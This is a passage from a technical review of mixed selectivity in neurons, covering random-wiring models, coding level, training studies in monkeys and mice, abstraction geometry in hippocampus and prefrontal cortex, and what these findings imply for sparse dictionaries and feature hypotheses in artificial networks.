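The monkeys in the 2013 study had learned both memory tasks before the recordings began, so the data cannot show whether training produced the mixing. It might come from random wiring between neurons, from learning, or from an advantage mixed codes have when neurons are noisy. The source matters for the sparse linear picture because a combination the brain has learned to represent is a plausible feature, while one that appears in any randomly wired layer may mean nothing to the animal.

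### How one cell mixes its inputs

*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews how cells produce nonlinear mixing. The relation between a neuron's input current and its firing rate is enough to produce it. The firing rate is usually a curved function of the current, and the neuron stays silent until the current reaches a threshold. If one input signals the tone and another the rule, and the cell needs both to reach the threshold, it fires only for one combination of tone and rule. Dendrites and synapses add further nonlinearities.

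Linear mixing is more delicate than nonlinear mixing, because the connections have to keep the cell on the straight part of its response curve. Tye and colleagues think pure selectivity is the exception in the cortex, found mainly where sensory signals enter and motor commands leave.

However, a brain cannot mix every variable with every other. With V two-valued variables there are 2^V conditions, and reaching the maximum dimensionality takes at least about as many neurons, which is more than a million for 20 variables. If the variables belong to two separate tasks with ten each, 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons are enough, provided that something selects the variables for the current task. Tye and colleagues propose that rhythmic activity and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how readily cells respond) do this.

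### What random wiring produces

Suppose each cell in a layer receives the tone a and the rule b of the lever task through random weights w₁ and w₂, and fires when w₁a + w₂b exceeds a threshold. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, and all cells have the same nonnegative threshold.

The cell receives w₁ + w₂ and −(w₁ + w₂) in the two "press" conditions, and w₁ − w₂ and −(w₁ − w₂) in the two "hold" conditions, so it can fire in at most one of each. If it fires in one press condition and one hold condition, the two share either the tone or the rule, so the cell has pure selectivity. If it fires in only one condition, it has nonlinear mixed selectivity.

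The proportions depend only on the coding level f, the fraction of conditions in which an average cell fires. A cell fires in one of the press conditions with probability 2f, and independently in one of the hold conditions with the same probability. This gives:

| Coding level f | Silent throughout, (1 − 2f)² | Nonlinear mixed, 4f(1 − 2f) | Pure, 4f² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
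| 0.1 | 64% | 32% | 4% |

When the threshold is zero, every cell fires in half the conditions and none mixes nonlinearly. As the threshold rises, a larger share of the cells that still respond are nonlinearly mixed, about nine in ten at a coding level of 0.1. These mixed cells divide evenly among the four conditions, so a large enough layer contains cells specialized for each, and a linear readout can implement all 16 dichotomies even though the layer has not been trained on the task.

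Tye and colleagues point out that the original version of Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning machine, already had a layer of randomly connected units between its input and its readout for this purpose. Random connections can also produce selective cells in networks with feedback connections. In *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014) simulated spiking neurons in which inhibition cancels the average input, leaving only the differences between stimuli to drive the cells. The network responded selectively and sparsely even though its connections were random.

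Real prefrontal wiring is not uniformly random. *Local organization of spatial and shape information in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that neighbouring neurons have similar selectivity even in untrained monkeys. The researchers had thought this organisation might appear only after training. So a trained animal's prefrontal cortex can have both mixed selectivity and some structure that the task did not create.

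### Coding level: telling inputs apart and tolerating noise

The threshold also determines how a random layer responds to similar inputs. A useful layer should respond differently to different situations (discrimination) and similarly to noisy versions of the same situation (generalisation). Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, showed that these two demands conflict and that the coding level sets the balance between them.

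A calculation shows why. Take a large random layer and compare the total input that each cell receives from two stimuli. For a noisy repeat of the same stimulus, let the totals have a correlation of 0.9 across cells. For a different but related stimulus, let the correlation be 0.5. If the totals follow a normal distribution, the proportion of the originally active cells that fire again is:

| Coding level | Noisy repeat (correlation 0.9) | Related stimulus (correlation 0.5) |
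|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 54% | 13% |

When about half the cells respond to each stimulus (a coding level of 0.5), a noisy repeat of a stimulus activates most of the same cells, but so does a different stimulus. At a coding level of 0.01, a different stimulus activates few of the same cells, but a noisy repeat fails to activate almost half of the original cells, because an input that barely pushes a cell over a high threshold can easily fall short the next time.

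Barak and colleagues found that the best coding level, the fraction of inputs a cell responds to, depends on the task but was close to 0.1 in all the realistic situations they analysed. This result is for randomly connected cells whose readout has to classify combinations of inputs despite noise, and it does not apply to every brain area or task.

Insect smell shows the same trade-off. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review of the fly's memory centre, gives two reasons why a fly should not use one cell per odour. With about 2,000 cells it could store only 2,000 odours, and it would miss a smell whenever that smell's cell failed. In *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations*, a calculation for the locust puts the response threshold about 2.5 standard deviations above the average input, so only about 1% of cells respond. That is about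 a tenth of the fraction that Barak and colleagues found optimal.

*Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* confirms that sparse activity is best for telling random stimuli apart, but finds that substantially denser activity is better for smooth transformations, such as those needed to control movement.

Prefrontal activity is also denser than one neuron in ten. Tye and colleagues estimate that a cue predicting an unpleasant event engages around 30–40% of prefrontal neurons, compared with 10–15% in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning. Activity was dense in the 2013 recordings too. The random-layer model might still describe these cells if generalisation matters more in their tasks than in the cases Barak and colleagues studied. Learning may instead have moved them away from the random starting point.

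### A random network compared with prefrontal data

Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2017), in *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties*, tested whether random wiring produces as much mixing as the prefrontal cortex shows. They reused the 2013 study's recordings, keeping the 90 of 248 neurons that had enough trials in all 24 conditions and averaged at least one spike per second. They counted a neuron as mixed if an analysis of variance found a significant interaction in its firing late in the second delay.

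Their model has two layers. The first contains a group of on-off cells for each value of each task variable, such as "object A came first". Each of the 90 cells in the second layer receives random weights from about a quarter of the first-layer cells and passes the total through a smooth threshold curve. The researchers matched the model's firing rates and trial-to-trial noise to the recordings, because noise can keep a statistical test from detecting an interaction. They also used larger input groups for the task and the second object, because more of the recorded cells responded to these than to the first object.

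The random network produced significantly less mixed selectivity than the recorded neurons. Adding a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, raised the mixing to the recorded level with only two adjustable parameters. The resulting model also matched the data on noise, on how evenly each cell responded across conditions, and on how much the cells clustered into groups with similar preferences.

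Learning from single inputs increases mixing, probably in part because strengthening a cell's strongest inputs widens the gaps between the totals it receives in different conditions. If the noise stays the same, an interaction that was already there stands out more clearly, so more cells pass the test for mixing.

The comparison shows that a simple random network is not enough to explain the data, but it is weaker evidence that learning accounts for the difference. The monkeys had finished their training, so only the model represents the stage before learning. The model also assumes that every input cell has pure selectivity. Signals pass through other areas before they reach the prefrontal cortex, and if cells in those areas already have mixed selectivity, random wiring could produce more mixed cells than the model does. Recordings from animals that have not yet learned the task can distinguish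 between these possibilities.

### Before and after training

Dang, Jaffe and colleagues made such recordings in six monkeys with no experimental experience (*Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, 2020; journal version 2021). The monkeys looked at the centre of a screen while two stimuli appeared in sequence. The stimuli were squares in different places in one version and different shapes in another. The monkeys got juice just for keeping their gaze still.

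Four of the monkeys then learned to compare the two stimuli and report with an eye movement whether they matched in location or shape. In the hardest version, they had to remember both properties. The researchers used the same equipment before and after training and recorded every neuron they could isolate, regardless of how it responded. They counted a neuron as nonlinearly mixed if its preference for a location or shape depended on whether the trial was a match or whether the stimulus came first or second.

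Training modestly increased the proportion of such neurons for location but not for shape. The largest increase was in area 9/46, in the middle of the upper part of the prefrontal cortex. Having to remember location and shape together did not increase mixing of shape with the other variables. The amount of nonlinear mixing also did not predict whether the animal would answer correctly, which conflicts with the 2013 result on errors.

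Mice give a clearer example of mixing that depends on training. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* compared trained and untrained mice that ran through the same virtual maze and saw the same four combinations of cues. The trained mice had to combine a remembered cue with a later one to choose a turn. The mixed cells in the posterior cortex emerged with learning, so an automatic visual reaction to the second cue cannot explain them.

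This kind of training effect might differ more between regions as the task becomes more complex. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, compared the two regions in two trained monkeys. The animals saw a square, waited three seconds and saw a second square. They had to keep looking at the centre if the second square was in the same place as the first, and look at the second square if it wasn't. A neuron counted as nonlinearly mixed if its preference for location changed between the first and second square.

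| Test | Prefrontal | Parietal |
|---|---|---|
| Location with first or second square | 8.7% (35 of 404) | 4.4% (29 of 654) |
| The same, prefrontal sample as it was, parietal sample matched to it | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| The same, parietal sample as it was, prefrontal sample matched to it | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Location with first square or delay | 11.5% | 5.7% |

The matched samples contain equal proportions of neurons that respond to single variables, so the higher proportion of mixed neurons in prefrontal cortex is not just a result of greater selectivity overall. But few neurons in either area were mixed. A test at the 5% level labels about one neuron in twenty as mixed even if none is, so the 4.4% in parietal cortex is no more than chance would give. In prefrontal cortex, 35 cells passed the test, where chance would give about 20. The interaction was also weak on average. Its F-ratio, which is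 about 1 when there is no effect, averaged 1.04 in prefrontal cortex and 0.88 in parietal cortex.

These figures are compatible with the much stronger mixing reported in 2013, because cells in that experiment could show mixing in any of four kinds of interaction, and here in only one. Four independent tests at the 5% level would also label about 19% of cells as mixed by chance, which is one reason not to compare proportions between studies that use different tasks.

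During a session, as the monkeys learned where the non-matching square would appear, the average F-ratio rose from 0.99 to 1.15 in prefrontal cortex and from 0.96 to 1.02 in parietal cortex. The prefrontal averages were nearly equal on correct and error trials, at 0.95 and 0.96. The researchers took this as evidence that a loss of nonlinear information was not the main cause of errors, but noted that there may have been too little mixing for a decline to show. This caveat is important because both averages were at the level of no effect, so the result provides little evidence about the drop that Rigotti and colleagues found in a population with strong interactions.

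### Recording from the first session

Counting mixed neurons before and after training doesn't show how the code changes during it. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from two macaques, starting with their first session on a new rule. A colour appeared, blue or green, and then a shape, square or diamond. Only blue with square and green with diamond led to a reward. This is exclusive-or again, with colour and shape in place of tone and rule. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze still, and their learning showed in how often they looked away early on unrewarded trials.

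The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons, divided the sessions into four stages, and compared the neurons with two models. The formula for the lever task describes both models well. In the random model, p, q and g (a neuron's sensitivity to colour, to shape and to their interaction) are independent draws from the same distribution. In the minimal model, only g is large, because only the interaction predicts the reward.

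In the first stage, the neurons were statistically indistinguishable from the random model. A linear decoder could read the colour, the shape and their interaction from the population, as well as the width of the shape, which never affected the reward. By the fourth stage, the neurons had moved significantly towards the minimal model. Decoding accuracy had fallen for colour, shape and width, but not for the interaction. Average accuracy over all 35 ways of dividing the eight conditions into two equal groups had also fallen. The researchers found the same shift towards the minimal model when they re-analysed older recordings from monkeys before and after they learned a matching task.

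This is compatible with the before-and-after study by Dang and colleagues, in which nonlinear mixing rose with training. A neuron that responds only to the interaction counts as nonlinearly mixed in an analysis of variance. Training can therefore increase the number of such neurons while reducing the dimensionality of the population, because the neurons come to share one interaction.

A second experiment added two new colours that followed the same rule. At first the neurons mainly distinguished the new pair from the old one, which the researchers interpret as a response to novelty. Their selectivity then became randomly mixed, and later moved towards the minimal model, in which most cells respond to the colour's meaning for the task. Reward expectation cannot explain this change, because the reward is not yet predictable when only the colour is on the screen.

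The study's first stage covers about a quarter of the sessions, so it reflects early learning, when the monkeys already had some experience of the task. Each session sampled new neurons, so the results describe the population rather than changes in individual cells. The monkeys learned one rule in which width was never relevant, whereas the monkeys in the 2013 study had to switch between two tasks. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that this difference, along with training in stages, may explain why the 2013 study found high dimensionality in well-trained animals. Switching between conflicting tasks may require a code that keeps everything separate.

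### Noise after mixing and noise before it

Mixing could also be useful in itself, because it makes a code more reliable. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared codes that use the same amount of energy. They describe a stimulus by K features, each with n possible values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one particular combination of O feature values. Order 1 is pure selectivity, and at order K each neuron responds to one complete stimulus.

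Three quantities determine how good the code is. The number of neurons is C(K, O) × nᴼ, with C(K, O) the number of ways to choose O features from K. The energy, the sum of the squared firing rates, is C(K, O), since one neuron fires for each choice of features. The squared distance between the two most similar activity patterns is 2 × C(K − 1, O − 1). Noise causes an error when it pushes a pattern more than half of the way to a neighbour. Dividing the squared distance by the energy gives 2O/K, which always rises with the order. For six features with ten values each:

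| Order | Neurons | Energy | Squared distance | Distance squared per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For the same energy, patterns in the order-6 code are √6 (about 2.4) times as far apart as in the pure code. If half the distance between patterns in the pure code is three standard deviations of the noise, the error rate is at most about 9% for the pure code and at most one in ten million for the order-6 code. Johnston and colleagues found that some mixing almost always gave fewer errors than none.

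The order-6 code needs more neurons, and its errors can be larger. Every stimulus is equally far from every other in this code, so an error can produce any other stimulus, including one that differs in all six features. The pure code makes more errors, but each usually gets just one feature wrong, so it may be preferable if small mistakes do little harm.

The order-6 code consists of grandmother cells, but Johnston and colleagues point out that rotating the patterns can make almost every neuron respond to every stimulus without changing the distances between the patterns. The code's advantage comes from its high dimensionality, so that advantage is compatible with the dense activity of the prefrontal cortex.

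In this analysis the noise arises after the mixing, on the way to the readout. Mixing protects a signal from this noise but is itself vulnerable to noise that enters earlier, as the table of noisy repeats showed. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a randomly connected network and added growing amounts of noise to its input. All kinds of selectivity declined, but mixed selectivity disappeared faster than selectivity for single variables, and performance fell along with it. This pattern would fit the 2013 error trials, in which the interactions weakened but the separate responses to the objects survived.

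### When mixing does harm

When several stimuli are present together, such as two objects in a scene, a neuron's response is often a mixture of its responses to each one alone. Orhan and Ma (2015), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, found that common forms of this mixing can severely impair the decoding of the individual stimuli.

In a simple linear case, a neuron's response to two stimuli with values s₁ and s₂ is w·s₁ + (1 − w)·s₂, which equals their average plus (w − ½) times their difference. If w is ½ for every neuron, the population encodes only the average, and no decoder can recover the separate values. If half of the neurons have w = 0.6 and the others w = 0.4, the difference is recoverable, but its signal is only a fifth as strong as in a population where each neuron responds to just one stimulus. If the noise is independent and equally large in each neuron, estimating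 the difference equally well would take 25 times as many neurons.

The two analyses are compatible. Johnston and colleagues measure how often a decoder identifies the correct combination, using mixed codes that give each combination its own neurons or directions. Orhan and Ma measure how precisely a decoder can recover each stimulus from responses that blend them. In the cases where Orhan and Ma find mixing harmful, it brings response patterns closer together, whereas the mixed codes of Johnston and colleagues push them apart.

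Limiting energy use can also favour less mixing. Tye and colleagues note that pure selectivity uses less energy than linear mixing when firing rates cannot be negative. Wójcik and colleagues trained artificial networks on their exclusive-or task with a penalty on activity, and the networks learned the minimal code. Combinations are worth the extra energy when everything about a stimulus has to be recoverable, but when only one combination matters, the code that uses the least energy drops everything else.

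### Mixed responses and learned features

A random layer mixes tone and rule before any training, and the neurons that Wójcik and colleagues recorded behaved like a random layer early in learning. A neuron or direction that responds to "high tone under rule 1" is therefore not evidence that the animal has learned a feature for this combination. Nor is the decoder's ability to read a shape's width, which never mattered in the task, evidence of a learned feature for width. In artificial networks, too, linear probes can recover properties of the input before any training.

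Comparisons over time are more informative. In the exclusive-or task, the interaction stayed decodable while colour, shape and width became less so, and cells came to prefer the interaction over its parts. One would expect this kind of change if learning had created an atom that means "this pair leads to a reward". A similar comparison with an untrained network is a useful control for a sparse dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a high score alone does not show that the dictionary has found what the network learned.

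Random wiring also creates many interactions in a layer that have no name and may be useless. Whether they count against the strong feature hypothesis depends on whether the readout uses them, which can't be determined from recordings of the layer alone.

The three explanations carry over to artificial networks to different degrees. Random wiring carries over because these networks start from random weights and their units apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum. The noise argument mostly doesn't, because an artificial unit computes nearly the same value every time and a large activation uses no more electricity than a small one. Neither errors nor energy use therefore push the unit towards conjunctions unless training adds noise or penalises activity. The codes of Johnston and colleagues also gain their reliability by using many more neurons than there are feature values, with 1,500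 neurons for 60 values in the order-2 example. A network in superposition has no spare neurons to use this way.

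## Context and stimulus in monkey hippocampus and prefrontal cortex: mixing that still generalises

A code of maximal dimensionality lets a linear readout produce any response in any condition, but training the readout in one condition does not help it in another. Suppose the four patterns of the lever task form a regular tetrahedron. A readout trained to distinguish the high tone from the low tone under rule 1 then performs at chance under rule 2. In a purely additive code, the four patterns can form a square. A tone readout trained under rule 1 then also works under rule 2, but no linear readout can separate press from hold.

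The cost of separating everything grows with the task. Ten two-valued variables give 1,024 conditions. In a fully separated code, experience with one condition gives no information about the others, so an animal would have to learn a response to each. In an additive code, eleven well-chosen conditions are enough to find the direction of every variable, because the patterns consist of a common offset and ten directions. (This is generalisation to new conditions. The coding level governs a different kind, generalisation to noisy repeats of a familiar one.)

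In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) looked for a neural code that mixes variables but still generalises. They recorded from monkeys that had to keep track of a hidden context, and devised two measures of how well the direction that encodes a variable in some conditions carries over to others.

### Two scores for a shared direction

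Ordinary decoding tests a readout on new trials from the conditions it was trained on. The *cross-condition generalisation score* is a readout's accuracy at decoding a variable in conditions left out of its training, averaged over all the ways of choosing the training conditions. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable *abstract* if its score is clearly higher than it would be for patterns at random positions.

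The *parallelism score* needs no readout. For two conditions on opposite sides of a dichotomy, the difference between their average patterns is the direction that codes the variable for that pair. The score is the average cosine of the angles between the directions for different pairs. It is 1 if all the directions are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles.

Eight conditions give four pairs and six angles, but the pairs can be formed in 24 ways. Bernardi and colleagues use the pairing with the highest average cosine and compare it with the same maximum for shuffled data. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024), which applies both scores to trained networks, instead holds the other variables constant within each pair.

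A parallelism score of 1 means that changing the variable moves the activity in the same direction regardless of the other variables. The distance may differ, because the score ignores the lengths of the difference vectors. The sparse linear picture likewise gives each feature one fixed direction. Bernardi and colleagues note that the vectors for words such as "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" share this geometry. The cosine between the tone's two difference vectors is 0.42 in the earlier table of invented rates that includes the nonlinear neuron 3.

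Generalisation can fail even when the directions are parallel. The two groups may be much closer together in the test conditions than in training, so that noise hides the difference between them. Or the directions of two variables may be far from perpendicular, so that changing one variable moves the patterns across the threshold for the other.

### Bending a square

Three neurons in the lever task could fire at 10 + 4a, 10 + 4b and 10 + g·ab, where a is the tone and b is the rule, as before. When g is 0, the third neuron is constant and the four activity patterns form a square. As g grows, two opposite corners of the square rise and the other two sink, and at g = 4 the patterns form a regular tetrahedron.

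The difference between high and low tone is (8, 0, 2g) under rule 1 and (8, 0, −2g) under rule 2, so the parallelism score for the tone is (16 − g²)/(16 + g²). For the generalisation test, a readout is trained to tell the tones apart using the two average patterns under rule 1, with its threshold halfway between them. Under rule 2, the patterns lie (16 − g²)/√(16 + g²) pulses per second from that threshold on the correct side. The table uses independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 pulses per second in each neuron.

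| g | Parallelism score for tone | Tone readout from rule 1, accuracy under rule 2 | Press or hold, accuracy from neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 98% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 97% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 91% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 76% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.00 | 50% | 98% |

A modest bend lowers the accuracy of the tone readout only slightly and makes press and hold fairly easy to tell apart. With a quarter of the noise, both accuracies exceed 99.9% at g = 2, so the trade-off nearly disappears. Bernardi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that placed eight conditions at the corners of a cube in a 100-dimensional space and then displaced each corner in a random direction. Generalisation and separability could both be close to perfect when there was little noise, but with five times as much, one declined smoothly as the other improved.

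Their version of the generalisation score also includes training pairs that differ in both variables, such as the high tone under rule 1 against the low tone under rule 2. When the conditions form a square, the two held-out patterns for such a pair fall exactly on the threshold, so accuracy is 50%. The average for tone or rule is therefore 0.75 even without noise. For press against hold, the average is 0 because the readout always gets both held-out conditions wrong. When eight conditions form a cube and six are used for training, the score for each of the cube's three variables is 1.

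### Four images and an unannounced context

In the experiment, a monkey held down a button and fixed its gaze on a screen, where one of four fractal images appeared for half a second. The correct response was to release the button for two of the images and to keep holding it for the other two. A correct response earned juice for two of the images. For the other two it earned nothing, but an error led to a time-out and a repeat of the same trial.

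After 50 to 70 trials the context changed without warning. The correct action reversed for all four images, and the reward changed for two of them. The monkeys did badly on the first image after a change, as one would expect. But on the other three they were above chance the first time each appeared, before they had any experience of it in the new context, and they then settled at about 90% correct. They had evidently inferred that if one image had changed, so had the rest. (A monkey could also manage this by memorising a large table of trial sequences, so the behaviour alone does not prove that it represents the context.)

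Four images in two contexts give eight conditions, each also uniquely identified by its combination of context, reward and correct action. Bernardi and colleagues ran every test on all 35 dichotomies that split the conditions into two groups of four, although they had stated in advance that they were interested in context, reward and action.

The recordings covered 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that had already mastered the task. Of these, 629 were in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is essential for memories of events. Another 414 were in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer surface of the frontal lobe, and 335 were in the anterior cingulate cortex, on its inner surface. As in the 2013 study, the analysis pooled cells from different sessions and so did not account for most of the fluctuations that cells share.

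### Which variables kept one direction

One analysis window ended just before the neurons could respond to the new image, so the activity in it could reflect only the context and the previous trial. Another window covered the 900 milliseconds after the response to the image began. In the table, "decodable" means that ordinary decoding worked but the direction did not carry over between conditions. The last row of each half gives the average accuracy of ordinary decoding over the 35 dichotomies. Bernardi and colleagues call this average the *shattering dimensionality*, though it is a proportion, not a number of axes.

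| | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal | Anterior cingulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the image** | | | |
| Context | abstract | abstract | abstract |
| Previous reward | abstract | abstract | abstract |
| Previous action | decodable | abstract | abstract |
| Average over 35 dichotomies | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| **After the image** | | | |
| Context | abstract | decodable | very weakly abstract |
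| Expected reward | abstract | abstract | abstract |
| Action | abstract | abstract | abstract |
| Average over 35 dichotomies | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Almost all dichotomies were decodable in every region, but very few were abstract. To test whether the high decodability required interaction terms, the researchers simulated a population in which the effects of context, reward and action add. Its eight patterns sit at the corners of a box whose side lengths were chosen to reproduce the measured generalisation scores. Average decoding accuracy over the 35 dichotomies was lower in this population than in the recordings, by more than ten times the standard deviation of the simulated results. The recorded patterns therefore form a bent box, in which a few directions stay roughly parallel but interaction terms are also present.

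The box model assumes equal noise in every direction, which isn't true of real neurons, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The bend may also be small. Before the image appeared, a few principal components captured most of the differences between conditions, even though nearly every dichotomy was decodable. In the lever example with g = 1 and a noise of 0.5, neuron 3 separates press from hold with 98% accuracy, but the interaction accounts for only 3% of the variance across conditions. A sparse dictionary with atoms for tone and rule alone would therefore reconstruct 97% of that variance but leave out press versus hold, the one variable the animal has to act on.

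The shared directions for context and reward are spread across the same mixed cells rather than confined to a few specialised ones. Neurons with pure selectivity for context, reward or action were rare, and removing them first lowered the generalisation scores about as fast as removing the neurons with the largest overall influence on the readouts.

The change after the image appeared matters for anyone who hopes to find a fixed atom for "context". In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a readout could still identify the context with about 90% accuracy, but a readout trained on only some conditions was at chance on the others. Before the image, the anterior cingulate cortex had similar decoding accuracy and a generalisation score of about 0.8. Bernardi and colleagues suspect that the change comes from combining context with image, which the monkey must do nonlinearly to choose the right action.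 They could not check this because the combining happens too quickly for their data to resolve.

The conditions held out to compute the score are new to the readout, but the monkey had met all eight conditions many times. We can therefore only assume that a high score predicts how an animal behaves in a situation it has never met. Bernardi and colleagues say that testing this would require many new situations within a session.

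### The context direction on error trials

The researchers also compared correct trials with errors, using activity from the window before the image appeared and leaving out the first trials after each change of context. They trained the readouts on correct trials only and tested them on both kinds. The table shows how much less accurately the readouts decoded context on error trials than on correct ones, with the standard deviation of each estimate.

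| Region | Fall in cross-condition generalisation | Fall in ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
| Anterior cingulate | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

The falls in generalisation are statistically significant and the falls in ordinary decoding are not, so Bernardi and colleagues conclude that good performance goes with the geometry of the information, and not just its presence. The figures support this less strongly than the pattern of significance suggests. In both frontal regions, the two falls are nearly the same size, and the main difference is that the estimate for ordinary decoding is about three times as noisy. The data are compatible with monkeys losing some information about context on error trials, whatever its format. The best evidence for a change in format comes from the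 hippocampus, but even there the gap between 0.107 and 0.069 is small compared with the uncertainty.

The 2013 error trials are also hard to compare directly with these. In that study, interaction terms weakened while the separate responses to the objects persisted, whereas here a direction shared between conditions weakened. Extra noise on error trials would weaken both, because it hides small interactions and makes a readout less reliable in conditions it was not trained on. Neither study tested its own error trials for the effect found in the other.

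### Hidden contexts in the human brain

Courellis and colleagues published a human version of the experiment in *Nature* in 2024. According to *The shape of our thoughts*, the team's own account of the work, they recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas of 17 patients. The patients had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could monitor their epileptic seizures. The patients learned to answer "left" or "right" to each image and earned 5 or 25 cents for a correct answer. As in the monkey task, the correct answer and the reward both depended on a hidden context.

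The monkeys finished their training before the recordings, but the patients learned during them, and not all of the patients could infer the new answers after a change of context. This let the team compare sessions with and without successful inference. In sessions with it, neurons in the hippocampus represented the context, and both context and image had above-chance generalisation scores. The other areas did not show this effect. The same geometry appeared whether patients worked out the associations themselves or the experimenters explained them beforehand.

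The patient result links abstract geometry to inference more closely than the monkey data do, because the geometry and the behaviour appeared together. But this is still a correlation, and patients who understood the task may also have been more attentive or less tired, either of which could make hippocampal activity easier to decode.

The restriction to the hippocampus is harder to reconcile with the monkey data, in which all three regions represented context abstractly before the image appeared. The monkeys' long training may have spread the code to the frontal lobe, and the patients' few sessions may have been too short for that. The frontal recordings in patients also came from the medial frontal cortex, which does not include the dorsolateral region. Samborska and colleagues found nearly the reverse of the human pattern in mice that solved a series of problems with the same structure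 but different physical layouts. Prefrontal neurons generalised across the problems, while hippocampal neurons were more specific to each one.

Context does not always shape human hippocampal activity, either. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* describes recordings from 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients, who learned four short stories that placed each of two people, such as famous actors, in two different contexts. The context made no detectable difference to the responses. This may be because the context in the stories is something to remember about a person, whereas in the reward task it decides which answer is right.

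Sometimes two situations share an axis but use it in opposite directions. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a readout was trained to tell left from right using the activity that encodes a participant's own position on a screen. It scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the participant chose to chase and 0.32 on the position of the prey the participant ignored. The second score is far enough below one half to show that the axis was the same but inverted. Sparse autoencoders usually add each atom only in positive amounts, so they would need one atom for "self on the left, ignored prey on the right" and another for the reverse, and neither has a simple meaning.

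### Naming the interaction terms

The monkey recordings fit the weak linear representation hypothesis well. Context and reward each had a direction in neural activity that held across many conditions, although the neurons mostly mixed the two. The strong feature hypothesis would also have to explain the rest of the activity.

Apart from their common offset, the eight patterns span at most seven axes, three of which are context, reward and action. If the patterns varied only along those three, a linear readout could separate just seven of the 35 dichotomies. These are the three variables themselves and the four dichotomies that group one corner of the box with its three neighbours. The high decodability of the recorded patterns must therefore come partly from the other four axes, which are interactions of context, reward and action.

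A defender of the strong hypothesis can again treat the interactions as features in their own right, as with "correct action" in the lever task, and here that defence is persuasive. The correct action for every image reverses when the context changes, so the interaction of context and action depends only on which image the monkey saw. It separates the two images that require a release in context 1 from the two that require a hold.

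If the dictionary has one atom for each image, context, reward and action, it has ten atoms, four of which are active at a time. Each atom has a plain meaning, and together they cover six of the seven axes, so a readout could implement 29 of the 35 dichotomies. The remaining axis is an interaction between context and the two images whose reward is the same in both contexts. A readout can also do better than chance on a dichotomy that it cannot implement perfectly, so average decoding accuracy can hardly distinguish this dictionary from a code with arbitrary interactions.

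The division into image pairs is one of the 35 dichotomies and was not among the few that stood out as abstract, but this does not settle the matter because the generalisation scores are biased against features of this kind. In the last row of the lever table, where g = 4, the activity is exactly the sum of three equally strong features at right angles to each other, one each for tone, rule and correct action. No code would be simpler for a dictionary to represent, yet each feature has a parallelism score of 0 and generalises at chance.

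This happens because, under a fixed rule, changing the tone also changes the correct action. The measured tone direction therefore always contains the action direction, added under one rule and subtracted under the other. A variable gets a high score only if its own direction is stronger than those of the features that change with it, so a low score does not show that the variable lacks a direction.

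Telling a real feature from an arbitrary interaction requires testing it with new stimuli. Wójcik and colleagues gave their monkeys new colours that followed the old exclusive-or rule, and after learning, the activity patterns for new and familiar colours lined up along a shared axis. They also simulated two populations. In the one with random mixing, a readout for any variable was at chance in conditions it had not been trained on. In the minimal population, where neurons respond only to the interaction, a readout for the interaction generalised perfectly, and readouts for colour and shape fell below chance. An interaction can thus become a reusable feature with a clear meaning, at least when monkeys practise a single rule for weeks and nothing else in the stimulus matters.

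The same defence is harder to make for larger tasks. Ten images and five contexts give 36 interaction axes between image and context. Action and reward, if each has two values, can account for at most two of them. Neural activity may not vary along the other 34, in which case a short dictionary would be enough. But in the 2013 recordings, which covered 24 conditions, the estimated dimensionality reached its maximum. That included five axes for three-way combinations of objects and task, which have no everyday name. If downstream neurons use axes like these, the strong hypothesis requires each one to have an understandable meaning.

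## Specialists or generalists: rat recordings and the 2026 survey of mouse cortex

Bernardi and colleagues found few neurons selective for context, reward or action alone. Mixed neurons could still fall into distinct types. One group might combine context and reward in a fixed proportion, and another might combine reward and action, so that a person could describe what every neuron did. Two teams looked for such types in rats and reached opposite conclusions. A 2026 survey of mouse cortex applied one method to 43 regions to resolve the disagreement.

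### Neurons as points

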